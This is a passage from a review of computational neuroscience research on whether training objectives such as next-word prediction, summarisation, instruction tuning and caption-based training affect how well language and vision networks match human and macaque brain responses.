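Nearly all language models first learn to predict missing or upcoming words. BERT, the starting point for most of the networks in *Neural Language Taskonomy*, learned to fill in hidden words before any fine-tuning. Neuroscientists disagree about whether this first objective explains why language models match brain responses, and whether training on further objectives improves the match.

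### Better word predictors match the brain better

*The neural architecture of language* (Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues, 2021) compared 43 language models with three sets of brain recordings. The models ranged in complexity from lists of word vectors such as GloVe to transformers such as BERT and GPT2-XL, in which the features of each word draw directly on those of other words. The recordings were fMRI responses to the Pereira sentences, fMRI from people listening to five-minute stories, and electrocorticography (ECoG, recorded with electrodes on the brain's surface) from people reading sentences word by word. Schrimpf and colleagues kept only voxels and electrodes that respond more to sentences than to made-up words. They fitted linear encoding models, divided each test correlation by the noise ceiling, and scored every model by its best layer.

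GPT2-XL did best overall, reaching nearly 100% of the ceiling for the Pereira sentences and the ECoG recordings but 32% for the stories. The ceilings were low, so a perfect score on the Pereira sentences means a correlation of only 0.32.

Schrimpf and colleagues measured how well each model predicts words by freezing its weights, training a linear classifier on its last layer to choose the next word, and testing the classifier on Wikipedia articles. Models that did better on this test also had higher brain scores (r = 0.44). Brain scores did not correlate with performance on GLUE, a standard collection of language tasks that includes judging grammar and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They concluded that the brain's language system, like the best models, is optimised to predict upcoming words.

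This conclusion goes well beyond what the correlation can support. A correlation of 0.44 accounts for about a fifth of the variance in brain scores, and the models differ in size, architecture and training text as well as in word prediction. Architecture alone mattered a good deal. With random weights, GPT2-XL still averaged about 51% of the ceiling, and the models' untrained scores correlated at 0.74 with their trained scores. For the Pereira sentences, the later work on data splits and sentence length casts doubt on both the trained and untrained scores. The analysis also ranks models by how well they predict words, whereas the conclusion is about prediction as an objective.

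Schrimpf and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem. They used existing models, and isolating the effect of the training objective would mean retraining many models from scratch on many tasks, which they considered too expensive. Even retraining might not isolate it, because engineers developed these architectures largely for their success at predicting words.

### A map of one hundred language representations

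In the same year, Antonello, Vo and colleagues (2021), in *Low-Dimensional Structure in the Space of Language Representations*, applied Taskonomy's transfer method to language. They collected 100 representations, meaning sets of features that describe each word of a text. Most were individual layers of language models and translation networks. Others were word vectors and the features from four tagging tasks, such as identifying parts of speech. They also included the GloVe vector of the next word, which stands for what an ideal next-word predictor would produce. Their procedure had three steps:

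1. For each representation, train a linear encoder that compresses the GloVe vectors of a text into 20 numbers, keeping whatever helps to reconstruct that representation.
2. For every pair of representations, train a linear decoder that predicts one of them from the other's 20 numbers.
3. For each target, rank the decoders by their errors on a held-out story, using the same pairwise comparisons as Taskonomy, and stack the rankings in a table.

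They then drew a map that places representations with similar rows in the table close together. The current word's vector lies near one end of the map and the next word's vector near the other. The layers of models that predict the next word, such as GPT-2, lie in order between them. Tagging tasks that depend on grammar form a cluster, while those that depend on meaning, such as named entity recognition, lie near the middle layers. The two main dimensions account for 22% and 10% of the variance in the table.

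A representation's profile in the space predicted how well its features would predict the fMRI responses of people listening to stories. When Antonello and colleagues projected the space's main dimension onto the cortex, it broadly followed the known hierarchy of language areas.

If language representations differ mainly along a few dimensions, many measures of their quality will rise and fall together. Any one of these measures, including next-word prediction, could then look like the reason for a good match with the brain.

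### General features or next-word prediction

Antonello and Huth (2024), in *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?*, tested this possibility directly. They measured how well each of 97 representations, from the same kinds of source, predicted the fMRI responses of five people who each listened to about five hours of podcast stories. They then correlated this prediction performance with three other measures.

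| What the representation predicts | Correlation with its match to the brain |
|---|---|
| The next word | 0.847 |
| The other 96 representations, on average | 0.864 |
| Features from an English-to-German translation network | 0.780 |

The general measure does about as well as next-word prediction, with no significant difference between them. The third row shows the problem with inferring from the first row that the brain predicts. The same reasoning would imply that the brain's objective is to translate English into German, although none of the five listeners spoke fluent German. Antonello and Huth argue that predicting the next word requires many kinds of information about language, and that features with all this information are useful for most language tasks and for predicting brain responses.

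The 97 representations come from only 14 networks and sets of word vectors, and neighbouring layers of one network resemble each other, so these correlations rest on fewer than 97 independent cases. The measure of generality also covers only what a linear encoder can reconstruct from GloVe vectors. Neither weakness restores the original inference, because Antonello and Huth need to show only that rival explanations fit about equally well.

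Their other test compares layers within one model. The last layer of GPT-2 is the best at predicting the next word, so if some part of the brain represents such predictions, the last layer should explain responses there that an earlier layer can't. The match with the brain peaked at 60% to 80% of the model's depth and then fell steeply. In a variance partitioning analysis of GPT-2 Small, which has twelve layers, the last layer explained no significant unique variance beyond the ninth anywhere in the cortex.

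This is good evidence that the recordings contain little that resembles the model's final guess. It is weaker evidence about objectives, because GPT-2's ninth layer acquired its features through the same next-word training as its twelfth. The result is therefore compatible with a brain that learned language by predicting and now represents something else. Antonello and Huth consider this version of the theory plausible but too vague to test. They also stress that their results are not evidence against predictive coding, the theory that the brain constantly predicts its input and learns from the errors.

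*Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models* (2026) supports their explanation with a different method. It breaks a model's activity down into a large hierarchy of features, only a few of which are active at once. The model's primary, general features predicted brain responses, but its idiosyncratic ones did not.

### Apparent anticipation of the next word

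Caucheteux, Gramfort and King (2023) analysed fMRI from 304 people listening to short stories and argue, in *Evidence of a predictive coding hierarchy in the human brain*, that the brain predicts at several timescales at once. Antonello and Huth describe an earlier version of this work, in which adding features of future words improved the prediction of brain responses. They also describe recordings by Goldstein and colleagues in which brain activity carried information about a word before the person heard it.

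Such signals can arise without prediction, because the words in a text depend on one another. For example, "Statue of" is likely to be followed by "Liberty". A brain that represented only the current words would therefore still produce activity that correlates with the next word.

Antonello (2026), in *Does the brain really know what word is coming next?*, describes how Schönmann and colleagues tested two systems that cannot predict, in place of the brain. One was a set of randomised vectors for individual words, and the other was a description of the sound. Both showed the same signs of anticipation that earlier studies had found in the brain. The brain may still predict upcoming words, but this kind of evidence can't show that it does.

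### Before and after training on summaries

The studies of next-word prediction compare models that differ in many ways at once. *Training language models to summarize narratives improves brain alignment* (Aw and Toneva, 2022) instead compares four language models designed for long texts (BART, LED, BigBird and LongT5) with versions of the same models trained further on BookSum, a collection of book chapters with human-written summaries. The chapters average more than 5,000 words and the summaries about 500.

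The brain data came from eight people who read a chapter of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* in the scanner, one word every half second. The chapter has 5,176 words, which gave about 1,300 scans per person in four runs. Aw and Toneva fitted ridge regressions on three runs and tested them on the fourth, after removing scans at the ends of the test run so that neighbouring sentences were not split between training and test data. They chose the ridge penalty by cross-validation. Because each person read the chapter only once, Aw and Toneva scored predictions mainly by whether they could be used to tell apart two stretches of 20 consecutive scans.

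In Aw and Toneva's study, all four models matched the brain significantly better after learning to summarise. The improvement appeared in every language region they examined, but only when the models received at least 20 words of context.

This design is stronger than comparing separately trained models because the two versions of each model have the same architecture, starting weights and number of features. When BART predicts brain responses better after training on BookSum than before, the extra training must be responsible.

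The extra training still combines a new objective with new text, and Aw and Toneva added controls to separate them:

- **Text.** A model might improve just by seeing more novels. They also compared the summarising models with base models that had trained on BookSum by predicting words, and report that the type of text did not explain the gain.
- **Summarising in general.** A version of BART that had learned to summarise CNN news articles did not match the brain substantially better than plain BART.
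- **Word prediction.** They tested how well each version could fill in missing words in the same Harry Potter chapter. BigBird and LED got significantly worse at this after BookSum, BART did not change significantly, and only LongT5 improved.

The last control bears directly on the argument of Schrimpf and colleagues, because in three of four cases the match with the brain improved while word prediction did not. The news control also shows that a task's name can be a poor description of what a network learns from it, since only summarising novels clearly helped, even though summarising news is the same kind of task.

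The baselines are less uniform than the design suggests. The baseline BigBird model had already learned to summarise patents, so learning to summarise in general can't explain its improvement. LongT5 had learned from web text, not mainly from books, so the extra training changed the type of text it was trained on more than it did for the other models.

Aw and Toneva interpret the gain as a deeper understanding of stories. They found larger improvements for scans in which characters appeared than for scans with emotions or movements. A narrower explanation, that the model has learned to keep track of who is who over a long text, would account for this result equally well.

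The study also complicates the ranking in *Neural Language Taskonomy*, where summarisation was among the best tasks for listening but not for reading. People in the study were reading, yet learning to summarise helped the models. The difference in that ranking may therefore depend more on whether people followed a story or read short, separate passages than on whether they listened or read.

### Does instruction tuning improve the match?

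Instruction tuning is further training on many examples of an instruction paired with a good response. It helps turn a model that continues text into one that answers requests. Studies of its effect on brain alignment have conflicting results.

Aw, Montariol and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-tuning Aligns LLMs to the Human Brain*, compared 8 base models with 17 instruction-tuned versions. Measured by linear predictivity, the tuned models' alignment with brain responses was 6.2% higher on average. The gains were 6.9% on the Pereira sentences, 3.8% on the Harry Potter chapter and 8.0% on a set of spoken stories. Trends were similar with RSA.

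In a controlled test, they also tuned the 7-billion-weight version of LLaMA, a language model from Meta, on 52,000 examples, then repeated the training with only the instructions deleted. Both tuned versions matched the brain better than the original, and the one trained with instructions improved more. Some of the gain therefore comes from the additional text and some from learning to follow instructions.

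Gao, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Increasing alignment of large language models with language processing*, found no such gain. They used brain scans and simultaneous eye tracking from 50 people reading five science articles. Across models with 774 million to 65 billion weights, larger models predicted both brain activity and eye movements better, but base and tuned models of the same size did equally well. The result held when they compared two newer LLaMA models and their tuned versions with fMRI from people listening to a Chinese audiobook.

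| | Aw and colleagues | Gao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model families | T5 and LLaMA | Mainly GPT-2 and LLaMA |
| Largest tuned model in the main test | 33 billion weights | 13 billion weights |
| Participants | 5 to 9 per experiment | 50 |
| Taken from the model | Features of each layer | Attention weights |
| Brain activity | Responses to the text in language regions | Responses across the brain when the eyes jump back to an earlier word |
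| Effect of tuning | 6.2% better on average | None |

The most important difference is probably what they took from the models. Gao and colleagues used attention weights, the numbers that determine how much each word draws on every earlier word. They chose these because readers go back to earlier words, so features computed from the sentence in its normal order don't line up with the scans. For each pair of words, they related the model's attention to the brain activity at the moments when the reader's eyes moved from the later word to the earlier one.

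Because this measure is built on attention weights, it may barely change after instruction tuning, even if the layers' features do. Gao and colleagues found that tuning changed attention to plain text very little, except in the 13-billion-weight version of Vicuna, which is LLaMA tuned on conversations. When they put a request, such as an instruction to translate, before a sentence, the tuned models' attention changed much more than the base models' did.

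The choice of models also matters. Both studies include LLaMA and Vicuna, and the disagreement is smaller for these models than the main results suggest. At 13 billion weights, Aw and colleagues report a score of 0.220 for LLaMA and 0.229 for Vicuna, a gain of 4%. At 33 billion weights, the gain is about 2% (0.227 to 0.232). They note that some larger models, including LLaMA, improved little or not at all, possibly because they were already close to the noise ceiling. Much of the average gain must therefore come from other models. Some of the T5 models were tuned on 15 million examples covering 1,836 tasks, while Vicuna was tuned on about 70,000 conversations, so the amount of tuning could explain part of the difference.

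In the study by Gao and colleagues, larger models also gave the regression more predictors. It had one for each attention head, a unit that computes its own set of attention weights, and LLaMA has 32 heads per layer at 7 billion weights and 64 at 65 billion. Tuned and base models of the same size had the same number of predictors. In a commentary on the study, *Larger language models better align with the reading brain*, Nastase (2025) argues that overfitting doesn't explain the effect of size, because the tests used held-out sentences and other studies found the same effect after reducing models to the same number of dimensions. One of the studies he cites, *Scaling laws for language encoding models in fMRI*, reports an improvement of about 15% with scale.

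Aw and colleagues also found that brain alignment rose with model size, with a correlation of 0.95 between alignment and the logarithm of the number of weights. They emphasise that alignment had a correlation of 0.81 with scores on a test of world knowledge, and suggest that a model's knowledge of the world shapes its match with the brain. But larger models generally know more, so these data can't separate knowledge from size. *From Language to Cognition* (2025) concludes instead that the formal side of language (its words and grammar) models the brain's language network better than the functional side (using language to think and act).

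The two studies do agree about behaviour. Aw and colleagues found that tuning generally didn't help models predict how long people take to read each word, and Gao and colleagues found no benefit for predicting eye movements. Gao and colleagues also show in their supplement that tuning made models worse at predicting the next word in the articles. The average error was 4.88 for LLaMA with 7 billion weights and 5.38 for Alpaca, a version of it tuned on 52,000 instructions. So the gain that Aw and colleagues found, if real, is unlikely to come from better word prediction.

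A third study, *Do Large Language Models Think Like the Brain?* (2025), agrees with Aw and colleagues. It compared 14 open models with fMRI data and reports that instruction tuning substantially improved the match. Overall, the evidence suggests that instruction tuning makes some models' features match brain responses slightly better, but this gain can disappear with a different measure or a larger model.

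Gao and colleagues also raise the possibility that tuning matters only when people are following instructions themselves, but say that no suitable open recordings exist. Their closest test used fMRI from people answering comprehension questions about the audiobook, and the results were inconsistent. The base model scored higher than the tuned model at 8 billion weights (0.219 against 0.211) but lower at 70 billion (0.243 against 0.259), though no brain area showed a significant difference between the two larger models.

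### Training for creativity and for reasoning

In *Large Language Models Align with the Human Brain during Creative Thinking*, Ismayilzada, Luchini and colleagues (2026) used brain recordings from an earlier experiment in which 170 people thought of unusual uses for everyday objects. In a control task, the same people thought of an object's typical properties. Ismayilzada and colleagues gave language models the same instructions and compared the models with the brain recordings using RSA, because each person had seen only about 23 objects per task, too few to fit a regression.

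The researchers focused on the default mode network, a group of brain areas linked with creative thought. While the models were processing the instructions, larger models matched this network better (r = 0.55), and so did models that produced more creative answers (r = 0.52). Neither correlation was significant for the control task or for a network that handles movement and touch. Both lost significance when the researchers removed the instructions from the prompt. However, average alignment was similar for the creative and control tasks in most analyses, so the result is about which models match the network better, and the match itself isn't specific to creativity.

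The part that bears on objectives compares versions of one model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, after different kinds of post-training, the training that follows the initial word-prediction phase. Four people had rated the creativity of each participant's answers, so Ismayilzada and colleagues could split the brain responses into those that accompanied more creative answers and those that accompanied less creative ones. Once the models had generated their own answers, they showed different patterns:

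| Post-training | More creative responses | Less creative responses |
|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | Positive alignment | Positive alignment |
| Creativity, with a specially designed method | Positive alignment | No reliable positive alignment |
| Imitating the worked reasoning of another model | Negative alignment | No reliable negative alignment |

Two more versions of the model were trained on the same creativity data with standard methods, and both kept their positive alignment with the less creative responses. This control is more precise than any in the summarisation or instruction studies, because the versions share a starting model and data and differ only in training method. It suggests that the training method can affect a model's alignment, beyond the content of the data.

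The result for reasoning is less clear. In a second model family, Qwen, the version trained to imitate worked reasoning aligned positively with less creative responses, but so did the mathematics model it was built from. That model had been trained on mathematical text but not yet on imitating reasoning, so the effect in Qwen may come from the mathematics training.

Ismayilzada and colleagues describe all of these findings as associations, and there are several reasons for their caution. They scored each model by its best layer, and the depth of that layer depended on whether they used the last word's features or averaged over all words. The models' answers also included long reasoning that varied in length and content between versions, so a difference in alignment could reflect what a model wrote as well as how it represents the object. Finally, 23 objects give only 253 pairs per person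 for RSA.

### Removing information from a model's features

All of these studies change a network, or swap one for another, and then compare scores. Researchers can also keep the network unchanged and remove one kind of information from its features. If the features then match brain responses less well, that information contributed to the match.

A common way to do this is to regress the features on the property and keep what is left over. Let $X$ be the table of features, with one row per word or sentence, and $Z$ a table that describes the property, such as the length of each sentence or the depth of its grammatical structure. The cleaned features are

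$$X' = X - ZB, \qquad B = (Z^\top Z + \lambda I)^{-1} Z^\top X .$$

If one feature rises by 0.5 for every additional word in a sentence, the method subtracts 0.5 times the sentence length from it, and what remains no longer varies linearly with length. The researcher then fits a new encoding model to the adjusted features $X'$ and compares its score with the original. If removing grammatical depth lowers $R^2$ from 0.20 to 0.16, then 0.04 of the score depended on linear information about depth. Removing a random property of the same size shows how much of the fall is due to the procedure itself.

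Ranking tasks by how well their networks predict brain responses doesn't show what the networks share. A network that parses sentences and a network that judges sentiment both represent some grammatical information. Comparing each network's score before and after removing that information would show how much it contributes, without changing the architecture, the training text or the number of features.

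Aw and Toneva report that Toneva and colleagues applied this idea by separating the meaning that words have in combination from the meanings of the individual words. The combined meaning predicted fMRI responses in the front and back of the temporal lobe, so the match there doesn't come from single words alone. According to *Cognitive Computational Neuroscience of Language*, Kauf and colleagues systematically manipulated English sentences to find out which features of a text affect how well language models match the brain.

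Choosing what to remove can also change how models compare. Gao and colleagues subtracted patterns that all their models share, such as attending to the previous word, from the attention weights. After this subtraction, the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA predicted brain responses significantly better than the 7-billion-parameter version in parts of both hemispheres. Without it, the two models did not differ significantly in any area.

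The regression removes only what is linearly related to the property, so nonlinear traces may survive. Properties of language are also correlated. Long sentences tend to have deeper grammatical structure, so removing length also removes some information about grammar, and a fall in the score doesn't show which of the two the brain responses depend on. Schönmann and colleagues encountered a related problem with next-word prediction. Earlier studies had removed next-word information in this way to try to rule out ordinary links between neighbouring words. Antonello reports that the correction did not work and that systems unable to predict still appeared to anticipate the next word.

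## Whether training on captions gives better models of visual cortex

The last two sections compared networks that process text with brain responses to text. Some vision networks also learn from language, because their training pictures come with captions. If captions make a network a better model of visual cortex than object labels do, that is another way the training objective matters for vision. Some neuroscientists also take the success of such networks as a sign that language shapes what people's visual cortex represents.

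### How CLIP learns from captions

The best-known network of this kind is CLIP (contrastive language–image pretraining), from OpenAI. It consists of an image encoder and a text encoder that learn together. One training step works like this:

1. Take a batch of $N$ pictures with their captions.
2. The image encoder turns each picture into a list of numbers, and the text encoder turns each caption into a list of the same length.
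3. Compute the cosine similarity $s_{ij}$ between every picture $i$ and every caption $j$.
4. Treat each picture as a multiple-choice question with all $N$ captions as the options, and each caption as a question with all $N$ pictures as the options. Adjust both encoders so that the right answers become more probable.

The loss for picture $i$ is

$$-\log\frac{\exp(s_{ii}/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(s_{ij}/\tau)},$$

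where $\tau$ is a small number that sets how much a difference in similarity counts. The loss for a caption has the same form, with the sum running over pictures. Suppose a picture of a dog catching a frisbee has a similarity of 0.3 with its own caption, 0.2 with "a dog asleep on a sofa" and 0.1 with "a plate of pasta". With $\tau = 0.1$, the right caption gets a probability of 0.67. If training raises its similarity to 0.5, the probability rises to 0.94.

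A network trained on ImageNet labels also learns to choose the right option, but always from the same thousand categories. If the label for this picture is the dog's breed, the loss doesn't reward the network for representing the frisbee or the jump. CLIP is trained to distinguish the frisbee caption from the sofa caption, and recognising the dog isn't enough to do that.

SimCLR, the self-supervised network from earlier sections, has nearly the same loss as CLIP, but it matches two altered copies of a picture instead of a picture and its caption. Comparing the two networks therefore nearly isolates what captions add, as long as both learn from the same pictures. When comparing CLIP with the brain, researchers usually use only its image encoder.

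### The Natural Scenes Dataset

Most of the brain evidence comes from the Natural Scenes Dataset. Eight people each viewed 9,000 to 10,000 different colour photographs over 30 to 40 sessions in a scanner with an unusually strong magnet. Each photograph appeared for three seconds, up to three times, and the participants reported whether they had seen it before. All eight were assigned a common set of 1,000 photographs, though only 515 of these were seen three times by everyone. The photographs come from COCO, a public collection in which each picture has captions written by five people, but the participants did not see the captions.

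Wang, Kay and colleagues (2023) used these recordings in *Better models of human high-level visual cortex*. The team, which included all three researchers behind *Neural Taskonomy*, found that CLIP's features predicted responses in high-level visual cortex better than the features of networks trained on labels.

They credit both the captions and the size and variety of the training set, and the main difficulty is separating the two. *The perceptual primacy of feeling* points out that CLIP learned from 400 million pairs of pictures and text, while the usual ImageNet networks learned from 1.1 million pictures. CLIP's pictures were probably also more varied. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) report in *Combined evidence from artificial neural networks and human brain-lesion models* that Wang, Kay and colleagues addressed this by comparing a CLIP-style network with a self-supervised one trained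 on the same captioned photographs, a set called YFCC15M. The advantage of captions shrank, and what remained was mainly in areas that respond to bodies and faces.

### Predicting visual cortex from captions alone

Doerig, Kietzmann and colleagues (2025), in *High-level visual representations in the human brain*, modelled brain responses to photographs using only their captions. They passed each photograph's five COCO captions through MPNet, a language model adapted to represent whole sentences, and averaged the results into 768 numbers. They then used RSA and ridge regression to compare these numbers with the brain responses of people who had seen only the photographs. They found a match with both methods across higher visual areas in the ventral, lateral and parietal parts of the visual system. On the 515 shared photographs, the regression's accuracy came close to the agreement between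 one participant's voxels and the average of the other seven participants.

The regression can also predict a response to a sentence without any picture. Doerig and colleagues wrote five sentences about people, such as "Some children playing", and five about places, such as "Houses along a street". Predicted activity was higher for the sentences about people in the known face and body areas, and higher for those about places in PPA and OPA.

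They then removed information from the captions to find out what the match depends on. Both a plain list of the objects in each photograph and an MPNet embedding of the object names did worse than the full captions in every region. The captions' nouns alone did worse everywhere except in early visual cortex. Averaging the embeddings of separate words did worse than embedding the whole sentence. Word order hardly mattered, since scrambled captions gave embeddings that correlated at 0.91 with the originals. The match seems to depend on which things appear together in a scene, and little on grammar.

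Caption quality also matters. *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception* replaced the COCO captions, which average 11 words, with captions written by five vision-language models, some averaging 28 to 37 words. The COCO captions predicted brain responses worst. With the best machine captions, the average correlation rose from about 0.34 to 0.37 in body-selective areas, from 0.29 to 0.31 in face-selective areas and from 0.32 to 0.36 in place-selective areas.

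In the same study, two language models adapted to tasks such as judging whether sentences have similar meanings predicted visual cortex better than two that had learned only to predict the next word, including the much newer Llama 3.1. This suggests that the task objective affects the match even when the network has never processed a picture, but the models also differ in age, size and training text, so the comparison isn't a controlled test of the objective.

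### Comparisons with the same pictures

Doerig and colleagues also ran one of the best-controlled tests of captions as a training target. They trained ten vision networks to output the MPNet embedding of a photograph's captions and ten others to output the list of objects in the photograph. Both sets had the same ten-layer recurrent architecture, in which later layers feed back into earlier ones, and the same random starts. They also trained on the same 48,236 COCO photographs, none of which were in the Natural Scenes Dataset.

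The caption-trained networks matched the brain significantly better across a wide range of higher visual areas. The researchers got the same result with a ResNet-50. Object categories could be read out equally well from the caption-trained and label-trained networks, but the label-trained networks contained less of the information in the captions.

Other studies compare a caption-trained network with a self-supervised one trained on the same pictures. *Controlled Assessment of CLIP-Style Language-Aligned Vision Models* used SLIP, a family of networks from Meta that come in three sizes of one architecture, all trained on YFCC15M with SimCLR's objective, CLIP's, or both. Chen and colleagues compared a CLIP network and a SimCLR network trained on the same dataset, using fMRI from four experiments in which people looked at pictures of objects.

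| Comparison | Rival network | Effect of captions on the match |
|---|---|---|
| Doerig and colleagues | Labels, same photographs | Better across higher visual areas |
| Wang, Kay and colleagues | Self-supervised, same photographs | Small advantage, mainly in body and face areas |
| *Controlled Assessment of CLIP-Style Language-Aligned Vision Models* | Self-supervised, same photographs | Mixed |
| Chen and colleagues | Self-supervised, same photographs | Added something in two of four experiments |

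Training on captions gives clearly better models of visual cortex than training on labels, but its advantage over training without language is small and unreliable. The label-trained network may be a weak baseline, because a list of objects leaves out most of a scene. A self-supervised network is trained to tell whole images apart, so it also keeps information about the setting and layout.

The choice of measure may contribute to the difference. Doerig and colleagues used RSA on the last layer before the output, where the training target has the most influence. By this measure, their network also beat almost all of 13 well-known networks, including CLIP, despite its tiny training set. Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf (2026), in *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex*, instead fitted ridge regressions and chose the best layer for each region. In their comparison,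 CLIP and the recent self-supervised networks DINOv2 and DINOv3 reached similar alignment, although they differ greatly in size and training data.

Chen and colleagues object that a small training set is unfair to CLIP, which needs a lot of data. When trained on YFCC15M, CLIP classified 40.4% of ImageNet pictures correctly without any training on ImageNet labels, compared with 76.2% for OpenAI's version, which was trained on 400 million pictures. The objection is reasonable, because a comparison on 15 million pictures can't show what captions would add with 400 million, and nobody in these studies trained a self-supervised model on OpenAI's full set.

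### The same test in monkeys

Even a reliable advantage for captions would not show that visual cortex is related to language. In *Monkey See, Model Knew*, Conwell, McMahon and colleagues (2025) proposed testing this with an animal that lacks language. If language features predict human visual cortex because language has reshaped it, they should predict that animal's visual cortex much less well.

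The researchers used 1,000 captioned photographs from the Natural Scenes Dataset. The human data were fMRI responses from the four participants who had seen every photograph three times. The researchers also showed the photographs to six macaques. Five had electrodes in inferotemporal cortex (IT), the last stage of the monkey's ventral stream, with 394 recording sites in all. The sixth had 34 sites in V1. Each photograph appeared for 150 milliseconds, and most monkeys saw it about twenty to forty times.

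They compared 13 vision networks trained without labels or captions, 10 networks trained with captions, such as CLIP, and 16 language models that received only the COCO captions. For every voxel and recording site, they fitted a ridge regression on 500 photographs and tested it on the other 500. The table gives the average correlation for each type of model, using its best layer.

| Region | Vision only | Vision with captions | Language only |
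|---|---|---|---|
| Human high-level ventral cortex | 0.365 | 0.365 | 0.332 |
| Macaque IT | 0.441 | 0.415 | 0.338 |
| Human early visual cortex | 0.335 | 0.333 | 0.178 |
| Macaque V1 | 0.341 | 0.348 | 0.107 |

Language models predicted macaque IT about as well as they predicted the human areas. They predicted early areas poorly in both species, so their success can't come just from having many features. Language models that predicted human responses better also tended to predict monkey responses better (rank correlation 0.64). In the human data, networks trained with captions had no advantage over networks trained on pictures alone.

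Conwell and colleagues favour a common-cause explanation, in which visual cortex responses and captions both depend on what is in the scene and neither has to depend on the other. Photographs of horses in a field resemble one another in shape, colour and setting, and people describe them in similar words. The same is true of photographs of kitchens. Neurons that respond to four-legged bodies on grass will respond similarly to all the horse pictures, in a person or a monkey. A regression on the captions can predict those responses because the captions group the pictures in the same way.

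This interpretation fits the results on captions well. Nouns account for much of the match, word order accounts for almost none, and longer descriptions predict brain responses better. Doerig and colleagues themselves suggested that their method might work in macaques, and they deny that visual representations have distinctive features of language such as syntax.

### What language might still add in humans

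The monkey result refutes one argument that language affects human vision, but it doesn't show that language has no effect. In macaques, the language models scored about 23% below the vision networks, compared with 9% in humans. Conwell and colleagues investigated this difference with variance partitioning, predicting the human responses from the macaque recordings, the best vision network and the best language model. Of the variance that these three explained together, 67% was shared between the macaque recordings and at least one of the models. The vision network alone accounted for 18.4% and the language model alone for 14.6%.

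They conclude that the difference between the species isn't mainly about language, since the vision network explains slightly more than language features do of the human responses that 394 recording sites in five monkeys failed to predict. But the claim that language affects human vision requires only that language features explain some of this remainder, and they do. The remainder also may not be specific to humans. It could reflect the difference between electrodes and fMRI, or the monkeys' limited experience of the world outside a laboratory.

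The best reply so far to the monkey result comes from Chen and colleagues' study of 33 stroke patients whose visual cortex was intact but who had varying damage to the fibres linking it with language areas. In the scanner, each patient viewed grey pictures of 14 fruits and vegetables and judged whether the real thing was typically red. The researchers used RSA to measure how well three ResNet-50 networks (CLIP, a label-trained network and the self-supervised MoCo) matched each patient's high-level ventral cortex. They then related the match to the condition of the fibres, estimated from how water diffuses along them.

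Patients with better-preserved fibres between visual cortex and the left angular gyrus, a region involved in language, had responses more like CLIP's (r = 0.41) and less like MoCo's (r = −0.51), after the researchers corrected for the overlap between networks and the amount of damage. The fibres to the right angular gyrus showed no such relation. This matters for the common-cause explanation because all the patients saw the same pictures and the researchers used the same networks throughout, so neither the scenes nor CLIP's larger training set can easily explain why the match varied from patient to patient.

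The evidence is still thin. Fourteen pictures give only 91 pairwise distances per patient. The researchers tested the fibres to six language regions, and only those to the left angular gyrus gave a significant result (p = 0.020, not corrected for the six tests). That region isn't purely a language area, because it combines information from several senses. When the researchers replaced the networks with the CLIP and SimCLR pair trained on the same pictures, the correlation was 0.34 for the left side and 0.18 for the right, a difference too small to establish with 33 people.

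*When Vision Learns to Speak* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) challenges the monkey result itself. This conference abstract, from a group that overlaps with Chen's, also compares human fMRI with macaque recordings for the same pictures. It reports that CLIP predicted the human responses better, while MoCo matched the macaques better. A larger training set alone should help CLIP in both species, but more varied training pictures might help it only in humans, who have seen much more of the world than laboratory monkeys. Conwell and colleagues found no advantage for caption-trained networks in either species' high-level areas, and it is hard to tell why the results differ because the abstract gives no scores.

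These studies suggest that most of the match between captions and high-level visual cortex does not depend on language in the brain, although a smaller part may in humans. If so, a vision network trained on captions is a good model mainly because captions describe scenes richly.

### Which visual areas gain most

The evidence for a benefit from captions is most consistent in the extrastriate body area, which responds to bodies and lies towards the side of the brain. Wang, Kay and colleagues found part of the remaining advantage of captions there. Conwell and colleagues found that the language model's share of the human remainder was largest in anterior and lateral areas, especially this one, while the vision network's share was larger further back. They point to evidence that the area represents how bodies and objects are arranged in a scene, the kind of thing captions describe.

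The results for faces conflict. Wang, Kay and colleagues also found an advantage in the fusiform face area, whereas Wen and colleagues found none in face-selective cortex and a smaller one for living things than for other objects. In the original comparison by Chen and colleagues, CLIP explained part of the brain response that the other two networks did not. This effect appeared in object areas on the side and underside of the left hemisphere, in both hearing people and deaf signers who were naming pictures. When CLIP and SimCLR were trained on the same pictures, the effects were no longer significant and the bias toward the left hemisphere disappeared, so the location may depend more on the training pictures than on language.

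In vision networks, early layers match early visual areas and later layers match areas further forward in the brain. *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* (2026) reports that language models given captions don't show this gradient, as one would expect of models that never process an image.

These gains all come from still photographs and may not extend to moving scenes. *Language model prediction of visual cortex responses to dynamic social scenes* notes that lateral areas respond especially to people interacting in moving scenes, while the match between captions and the ventral stream depends strongly on nouns. Conwell and colleagues cite later work in which descriptions of moving events did not predict visual cortex responses the way captions of photographs do. Language features may therefore fail for moving scenes in the lateral areas where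 they help most with photographs.

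## The view that different objectives lead to similar representations

The training task made a large difference to how well networks predicted responses in V4, where semantic tasks did best, but almost none in V1. Networks trained on captions predicted brain responses only slightly better than networks trained on the same pictures without language. Such small differences would be expected if different tasks lead networks to learn much the same features, or at least the features that brains also have. Knowing which task best predicts a brain area would then tell us little about that area, because many other tasks would have produced nearly the same features.

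### Estimating position and naming categories

Responses in the ventral stream carry information about an object's position and pose (how it is turned) as well as its identity. One group of researchers therefore asked whether a network trained only to estimate position and pose could match the ventral stream as well as a network trained to name objects.

The researchers made their training images with a 3D graphics engine, which renders an object at a chosen position, distance and angle. Because these settings and the object's category are known for every image, the same images can be used for both spatial and category tasks. The researchers trained convolutional networks with the same architecture to estimate spatial quantities, name categories, or do both. They then compared each network with recordings from the ventral stream, and the networks with one another, layer by layer.

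Networks trained to estimate a few spatial quantities matched the ventral stream about as well as networks trained to recognize hundreds of categories. The better a network estimated the spatial quantities, the better it matched. A direct comparison showed that the two kinds of network also had very similar early and middle layers, though their late layers differed more. The alignment scores alone could not have shown this similarity, since Höfling and colleagues found that many distinct models score equally on brain alignment.

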